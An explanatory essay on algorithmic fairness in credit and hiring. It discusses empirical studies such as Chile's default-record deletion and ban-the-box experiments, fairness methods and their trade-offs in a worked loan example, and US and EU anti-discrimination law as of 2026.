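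Most of the people who lost had no defaults but otherwise resembled people who had defaulted. They were poorer than average and took out small loans. The median interest rate on small consumer loans rose 5.3 percentage points from 26%, while the rate on large loans didn't change.

The estimates assume that the law had no effect on people whose predicted risk hardly changed. To check this, Liberman and colleagues compared people in that group whose defaults were just above and just below the 2.5 million peso limit, and found no difference in how their borrowing changed. The result is reassuring, but it can't confirm the assumption for people with no defaults, because everyone near the limit had already defaulted.

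They also estimated the losses that arise when lenders can't identify risky borrowers. Lenders then charge everyone more, and some safe borrowers stop borrowing even though a loan would benefit both sides. In their main scenario, the deletion increased these losses by 66%. If risky borrowers value loans much more than safe ones do, their gains could offset the losses. The calculation leaves out benefits outside the credit market, such as a better chance of getting a job.

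Liberman and colleagues used the same method to simulate deleting borrowers' gender. Predicted risk would change by less than 15% for 87% of borrowers. Of those whose predicted risk would rise by more than that, 98% would be women, and their borrowing would fall by about 7%. Including gender had lowered these women's predicted risk, so a lender that removed it to protect women would make it harder for them to get loans.

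In a similar change in 2017, US credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card after a year. Credit also shifted among people who had never had a record, away from those in parts of the market where records were common.

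Chile's law differs from revising one classifier because it affected every lender at once. If a single lender stops using default records, safe borrowers can go to a competitor that still uses them, and the lender may be left with riskier applicants. The law also removed the data, whereas a lender revising its own classifier can keep the records and use them to check who gains and who loses. Finally, Chilean banks could give more weight to the information they still had, so the study is a better guide to refitting a model without a variable than to averaging the variable out.

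### Bans on asking about criminal records

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about convictions on job applications. Supporters hope the laws will especially help Black men, who are more likely to have a criminal record. Agan and Starr tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018) by sending about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction.

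Employers that asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a conviction than those with one. But at companies that had to remove the question by law, the racial gap in callbacks grew. White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43% more afterwards.

Because other things might have changed between the two periods, Agan and Starr subtracted any change in the racial gap at comparison companies, which had never asked about convictions. Their working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), found some evidence that the gap changed both because employers called fewer Black applicants without a record and because they called more white applicants with one.

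Agan and Starr think employers exaggerated the difference between Black and white applicants' conviction rates. A rough calculation with figures from the working paper supports this. About 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans had a felony conviction, and having no conviction raised the chance of a callback by 5.2 percentage points. An employer who guessed from these rates would widen the racial gap in callbacks by 0.19 × 5.2, or about 1 point. The gap actually widened by about 4 points, which accurate guesses would explain only if conviction rates differed by about 77 points. The true difference is probably larger among young men than in the whole population, but surely not 77 points.

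The experiment measured callbacks, not jobs. These laws only delay the background check, so an applicant with a record might do better once he has met the employer. The Washington Examiner's *Study* reports that studies of employment have reached different conclusions. Shoag and Veuger conclude that the laws help low-skilled African American workers and probably harm women, who have fewer convictions. Doleac finds that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees became less likely to have a job.

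The employers in this experiment could guess an applicant's race from the name. A classifier without race or names as inputs can't respond to race in quite the same way. But if an employer removes criminal records and refits the classifier, postcode or schooling may take on some of their weight. Applicants from postcodes where criminal records are common will then lose out even if they have no record themselves.

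### Bans on employers' credit checks

Several US states and cities have stopped employers from using credit reports to screen applicants. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that these bans lowered the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points, though they might have been expected to help because Black job-seekers have poorer credit on average. The bans also raised the rate at which newly hired Black workers involuntarily left their jobs by 4 points.

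According to an early abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, Bartik and Nelson compared workers covered by the bans with workers who were not, using differences between places, dates and types of job. Their data came from a national household survey and state unemployment insurance records.

Their explanation is that employers without credit reports rely more on interviews, which are less precise for Black applicants. The random error in what an interview reveals has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black applicants than for white ones, so its variance is about 2.6 times (1.6²) as large. If errors are independent, an employer would need two or three interviews with a Black applicant to learn as much as from one with a white applicant. This would also explain why more new hires left, since employers with less reliable information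 make more bad matches.

According to the theory behind *Deleting a Signal*, banning information hurts the people for whom it was more precise than the alternatives. These people may not belong to the group that looks better on average in that information. Before removing an input, a lender can check how well the inputs it would keep predict repayment within each group.

Other research on credit-check bans found that employment rose among people living in areas with the lowest credit scores, and that employers began asking for more education and experience. A ban could help people with poor credit and still hurt Black job-seekers on average, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

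Employers who can't use credit reports can interview applicants instead, but a classifier that loses a variable has only its remaining inputs. If those inputs are less reliable for one group, the classifier will have more trouble identifying that group's low-risk members.

### Rewarding applicants who resemble a group

Many methods try to equalise approval rates by using group membership during training but not when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a method can help the wrong people. Without group membership as an input, a model can raise a group's approval rate only by favouring applicants whose other characteristics are typical of that group, whether or not they belong to it.

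In one simulation, a company had always hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. An ordinary model used experience and was 96% accurate, but it hired women at only 26% of the rate for men. A standard fairness method made the rates roughly equal but lowered accuracy to 74%. The new model favoured long hair, so it rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with much less.

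The researchers also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science, because nobody would knowingly give a hiring model data on hair length. Real admission rates for men and women were almost equal. To simulate past bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections, then applied the fairness method. Gender was hard to guess from the other data, with an AUC of only 0.59. Even so, the method changed the decisions for 43 students in the test data from acceptance to rejection, including 5 women whose other characteristics were more typical of men. Many of the students who gained a place were men whose characteristics were more typical of women.

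Separate thresholds for each group avoid this. Lipton and colleagues prove that they are the most accurate option for any given pair of approval rates. Within each group, they select the people most likely to succeed, so any other rule with the same rates must replace a stronger candidate with a weaker one. In the admissions data, separate thresholds brought women's admission rate almost level with men's, while the fairness method raised it to at most 78% of men's. Their accuracy was less than 1% below that of the fairness method. They can also be set so that no woman already accepted is rejected. The proof assumes that the probabilities are accurate. It concerns equal approval rates, so it doesn't directly cover equal opportunity.

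If the lender in the loan example matches scores across incomes to help B, income has the same role as hair length. High earners in B with a missed payment lose their loans because they look like members of A, and 12 in every 100 members of A gain loans because they look like members of B. Unlike hair length, income helps to predict repayment, but among people with a missed payment the lender now favours those less likely to repay.

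### Causal requirements when places are limited

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, extend the criticism to causal definitions of fairness. They imagine a college with a fixed number of places. Its decision-makers all want more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group, though they disagree about how much the second aim matters:

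value of admitting someone = chance of graduating if admitted + λ (if they belong to the group)

Each decision-maker has their own λ, which can be zero but not negative. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if all of them would prefer the same alternative. Some applicants, or even whole groups, may not do better under that alternative.

"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences" proves that college admissions policies satisfying counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness or counterfactual equalized odds are almost always dominated, meaning that every decision-maker who values both graduation and diversity would prefer the same alternative policy. The best policies for these decision-makers admit everyone above a threshold set for each group. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, and also among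 those who would not. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement for applicants who would graduate determine both thresholds, so the rates among applicants who would not graduate would match only by coincidence. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, each causal requirement led to fewer graduates and less diversity than some alternative.

Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, because the college had to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score. Applicants with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average over all the test scores they might have had as members of the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if every score is possible in the counterfactual world, every applicant must have the same chance.

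The same reasoning explains why the lender must give every applicant the same chance of approval when income is the chosen variable. A high earner with a missed payment would also have missed it on a low income, so those two kinds of applicant must have the same chance. A low earner with a clean record would also have had one on a high income, so those two kinds must match as well. A low earner with a missed payment would have had a clean record 60% of the time on a high income, so all four kinds must have the same chance. Unlike the college, the lender has no fixed number of loans to give, so it can meet the requirement by approving everyone. This raises B's approval rate from 65% to 100% and keeps 73% of the profit.

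The lottery result has exceptions. An admissions rule could still use facts that race doesn't affect, such as age. And if changing race would shift every applicant's test score by the same number of points, the college could set the thresholds for each race that far apart. Early examples of counterfactual fairness often assumed a constant shift. Silva says these examples were only illustrations. Nilforoshan and colleagues think a varying shift is more realistic, and they are probably right.

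A defender could also say that the college knows too little. As shown earlier, a lender that knew each applicant's type could satisfy counterfactual fairness and still refuse people who always miss payments. This reply is reasonable in theory, but few organisations have data that would reveal such types.

One could also reply that the theorem covers only graduates and diversity. Someone who believes that the effects of race should never decide an admission has a different aim and may accept fewer graduates to achieve it. Silva's account of counterfactual fairness fits this view, since it treats the choice of which effects to remove as a value judgement that people must make before modelling. The reply doesn't help a college that adopted counterfactual fairness to enrol more students from the underrepresented group. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that such a college should put its aims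 directly into the quantity it maximises, though they concede that agreeing on the weights and estimating the effects of each decision would be hard.

### Loans that harm the borrower

Every comparison so far has counted an approval as a gain, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the lender had refused the loan. Liu, Dean and colleagues named this problem in the title of their 2018 paper, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*.

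A small extension of the loan example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the expected credit score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Since the lender profits from any chance above 0.45, it makes many loans that damage the average borrower's credit. These are the average changes across all applicants in each group, counting a refusal as no change:

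| Classifier | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +3.4 | −4.6 |
| Income averaged out | +4.6 | −4.0 |
| Payment record averaged out | +8.4 | +4.2 |
| Expected counterfactual scores | −6.4 | −23.2 |
| Score distributions matched | −2.0 | −15.5 |

Group B's credit suffers most under the revision that gives its members the most loans, and improves only under the one that gives them the fewest. If the penalty for a default were only 50 points, B's average credit score would rise under all five classifiers, though by just 0.2 points with expected counterfactual scores.

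A loan also affects more than the borrower's credit score. A borrower who defaults may still have used the money to buy a car and keep a job, and a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere on worse terms. In Chile, the median interest rate just before the deletion was 45% on store cards and 26% on consumer loans from banks. To learn whether its new approvals help people, the lender would have to follow up the borrowers and some of the applicants it refused.

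*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues more generally that an algorithm's statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people. Its main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never let outsiders test whether the scores predict job performance. One video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If a tool like that treats two groups equally, revising it further only changes which applicants it rejects for no good reason.

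## What the law allows an organisation to change

The law can rule out the cheapest revision while allowing a more expensive one. If the lender could see each applicant's group, it could equalise approval rates between A and B and keep 98% of its profit, but if A and B are racial groups, this would almost certainly be illegal in the United States. Equalising approval rates across incomes would keep only 75% of the profit, but would carry much less legal risk because income is not a protected attribute.

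### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers more often, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance, a defence called business necessity.

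EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify. The EU's Court of Justice also treats the use of a proxy as direct discrimination if the proxy is inseparable from the protected attribute, so refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant counts as direct sex discrimination. A classifier that used the census column with the values "husband" and "wife" might face the same objection.

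US credit rules used to include an "effects test" based on *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, abolished it in a 2026 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The test let a lender defend a practice with unequal effects if the practice met a legitimate business need that less unequal methods could not reasonably meet as well. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) quotes the regulation's example of a minimum income for an overdraft. This requirement might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be legal if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

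The lender in the loan example could have used this defence for its 15-point gap, because income predicts repayment. A challenger would then have needed to find a better alternative. Averaging out income would have been a weak candidate, because it narrows the gap but reduces profit. Asking low earners why they missed a payment would have been a stronger one. If the answers were as informative as assumed earlier, the gap would fall to 7.5 points and profit would rise, provided that asking was cheap.

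### Using the protected attribute in a revision

Separate thresholds for each race or sex are disparate treatment, because two applicants with the same score can get different decisions. For employment tests, a 1991 US statute explicitly forbids different cut-offs or adjusted scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The EU allows some "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage. Its Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men if each candidate is considered individually, but it has rejected automatic priority. A lower threshold for one group applies automatically, so it would be hard to defend.

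Some causal methods have the same problem, although they look less like quotas. Chiappa's method, for example, corrects a woman's inputs but leaves a man's unchanged, so the organisation has to know each person's sex to make the decision. A man and a woman with identical records can then receive different scores.

Methods that use the attribute only in training are harder to classify legally. After an insurer or lender averages out race, applicants with the same other inputs get the same score regardless of race, but someone still used data on race to choose the weights. Fagan's survey of the legal literature shows that scholars disagree about how the law treats this. Kim argues that some ways of removing bias are not discrimination and need no special justification. Bent thinks that race-aware methods need the same justification as affirmative action, and Mayson warns that using race in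 a model may be intentional discrimination.

The timing of the change may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing how they differed by race. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups before anyone takes it. Revising a classifier for future applicants seems closer to redesigning a test, while withdrawing approvals already granted would be closer to what New Haven did.

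### Training on race after the 2023 admissions ruling

The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution applies to public bodies such as courts, while private lenders and employers mainly have to comply with statutes. Yang and Dobbie argue that leaving race out of a public body's algorithms, which many lawyers assume the clause requires, can defeat the clause's purpose. Other inputs can then stand in for race, and removing every correlated input would leave almost nothing to predict with. By their reasoning, a model trained on race can be more race-neutral than one trained without it if race is then averaged out. In their view, this upholds the clause, since the algorithm then treats nobody differently because of their race.

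The case against them became stronger in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-based university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. According to Fagan, the Court objected that the programmes lacked measurable objectives, used race negatively, relied on stereotypes and had no meaningful end point. The Court also warned that universities cannot do indirectly what they may not do directly.

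A white defendant could use this ruling to challenge Yang and Dobbie's method. In their bail simulation, averaging out race slightly raised the Black share of those released. The number of releases was fixed, so some white defendants would have lost their release. One of them could argue that he would have gone free if the court had never used data on race.

Yang and Dobbie's argument suggests the reply that the defendant benefited under the race-blind model because other inputs served as proxies for race, and that removing an unfair advantage does not penalise him for being white. The dispute is therefore over which model is the neutral starting point. The admissions ruling doesn't settle this, because the universities considered the race of individual applicants. Averaging gives nobody a bonus for their race, so it should be easier to defend than separate thresholds. The "minorities-as-whites"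 version is harder to defend, because it selects its training records by race and makes one race the standard for everyone.

Fagan notes that universities may still recruit using race-neutral facts, such as whether an applicant's parents went to college, even if those facts correlate with race. But they may not choose such facts to keep out a particular group. The legality of a revision can therefore depend on its purpose as well as its formula.

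### US credit rules in late 2026

The CFPB's rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. Neutral criteria are still illegal if they serve as proxies for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

The CFPB argues mainly that the credit statute's wording does not support disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on making housing "otherwise" unavailable because of race, whereas the credit statute only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. Opponents reply that a Senate committee told courts and agencies in a 1976 report that they could look at effects, and cited *Griggs*.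 They also point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans contains no language about effects, yet the Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that an exemption in that section makes sense only if such claims exist. This is reasonable, but the Court explained that part of its decision so briefly that it is hard to know how it would read the credit statute.

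Two groups have sued over the rule. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the first group, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit on 29 October. The statute protects lenders that relied on the rule in good faith while it was in force, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

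Federal enforcement has moved in the same direction. An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. But agencies cannot overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so people can still bring these claims over mortgages.

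The rule also makit harder for lenders to help a group openly. Lenders could previously limit "special purpose credit programs", which serve people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, to members of a particular race or sex. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* no longer allows them to use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The federal housing department is investigating Wells Fargo's programmes for households of colour. A coalition of states opposes that investigation, as the California Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).

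Lenders still need to be careful when testing their decisions for gaps between groups. Outside mortgage lending, US rules generally stop them from asking applicants about race or sex, so many estimate race from other data. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could continue, but it declined, partly because the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### Removing income

Income is not a protected characteristic under US credit law, although lenders may not discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance. The lender may therefore average out income, match scores across incomes or set separate thresholds for high and low earners. Its legal position is fairly strong if it wants to help low earners of every race. But if its internal documents show that it chose income because equalising across incomes would raise approvals for one race,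 a challenger could argue that it intentionally used income as a proxy for race. The new US wording covers an intention to advantage people as well as to disadvantage them.

Other laws may require the lender to consider income. US mortgage lenders must check that applicants can afford the payments, based on their income or assets, and EU consumer credit law requires lenders to consider income and expenses. The lender could remove income from the score and check affordability separately, but some decisions would still depend on income.

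US credit law also requires the lender to give refused applicants specific reasons. This is awkward for methods that use a lottery. If a low earner with a missed payment has a 60% chance of approval and loses the draw, "missed payment" is not a full explanation, because other people with the same income and record got loans.

### State laws

State law can be stricter than federal law. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association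 sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Setting separate thresholds by race does create this conflict, but a lender can often narrow a gap without treating anyone differently by race, by collecting better information or dropping a weak input.

Some states have rules specifically for automated decisions. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Under California's employment rules of October 2025, whether an employer tested for bias can be evidence in a discrimination case. Colorado has restricted insurers' use of algorithms and outside consumer data since 2021. It also passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its effective date.

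### EU rules on insurance and AI

In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices. Since 21 December 2012, insurers may not vary premiums or benefits by sex in new contracts. The European Commission's guidelines still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if they are risk factors in their own right.

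Lindholm and colleagues' small example shows why that condition is hard to apply. Smokers claim more often than non-smokers among both women and men, so smoking is a true risk factor. But most of the smokers are women, and this accounts for part of what an insurer that ignores sex would charge smokers. The guidelines do not specify how much of the effect an insurer may use for a factor that is partly a true risk factor and partly a proxy.

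The EU AI Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. Developers of such systems must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Many lenders will also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The equality laws apply in the meantime.

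Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes responsible for it as its provider, so a lender that revises a vendor's classifier could take on a provider's duties. Whether a change is substantial depends partly on whether the vendor planned for it in its original assessment. The lender should therefore ask the vendor before changing the scores.

The same amendment makes it easier to test for bias. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race or health, if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies a new Article 4a as the legal basis for such processing, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as an extension of the existing basis. A lender does not need this provision to test for bias by sex, age or income, because EU law does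 not class these as special-category data. The provision covers processing data on race to correct bias, but it does not permit different thresholds by race.

### Fairness measures that preserve inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that some popular fairness measures fit EU law poorly. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that predicts the recorded outcomes perfectly will always satisfy it. Equalized odds is one example, because a perfect model makes no errors in any group. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because even a perfect model can fail it.

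If the lender could foresee exactly who would repay, it would approve 61.6% of A and 50.8% of B. Those decisions would satisfy equalized odds but leave a gap of almost 11 points in approval rates. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU equality law aims to reduce existing disadvantage as well as stop new discrimination. An organisation that relies on a bias-preserving measure may therefore still have to justify the gap.

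Their argument is strongest when the recorded outcomes are biased, as with past hiring decisions. It is weaker for loans, because avoiding default is a legitimate aim and approving people who will not repay may harm them. They favour a measure that compares groups among people who are alike in some relevant way, but someone still has to choose what counts as relevant. If income is chosen, the lender's original classifier shows no gap between groups.

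### Requiring models to isolate legitimate predictors

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, focus on why an input is useful. They warn that if the law denies an algorithm a predictive attribute, the algorithm will tend to find proxies for it, even if nobody intends this. One of their proposals is to require models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect variables. To build one, a company would include the protected attribute in training and then neutralise it, as Pope and Sydnor do.

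In an invented example from Fagan, a bank predicts defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Both inputs predict default only because they indicate divorce, so their predictive power falls to zero when a statistician adds marital status to the model. Under Prince and Schwarcz's proposal, the bank could not use either input to distinguish between applicants.

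Fagan's own test is more lenient. A company would have to remove proxies only if it could do so without losing accuracy, for example by replacing them with an unrelated input that predicts equally well. Fagan admits that such an input is unlikely to exist in this example. The bank could then keep both proxies, unless lawmakers also capped how strongly a model's inputs may stand in for a protected attribute, as Fagan suggests they could.

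Prince and Schwarcz's proposal, like averaging out group, would leave the lender's 15-point gap unchanged. It would also require data on protected attributes that many US lenders may not collect, and training on race could face the same legal challenge as Yang and Dobbie's method. But the current US credit rule leaves the problem they describe largely unsolved, because it covers proxies that people use intentionally and not those an algorithm finds by itself.
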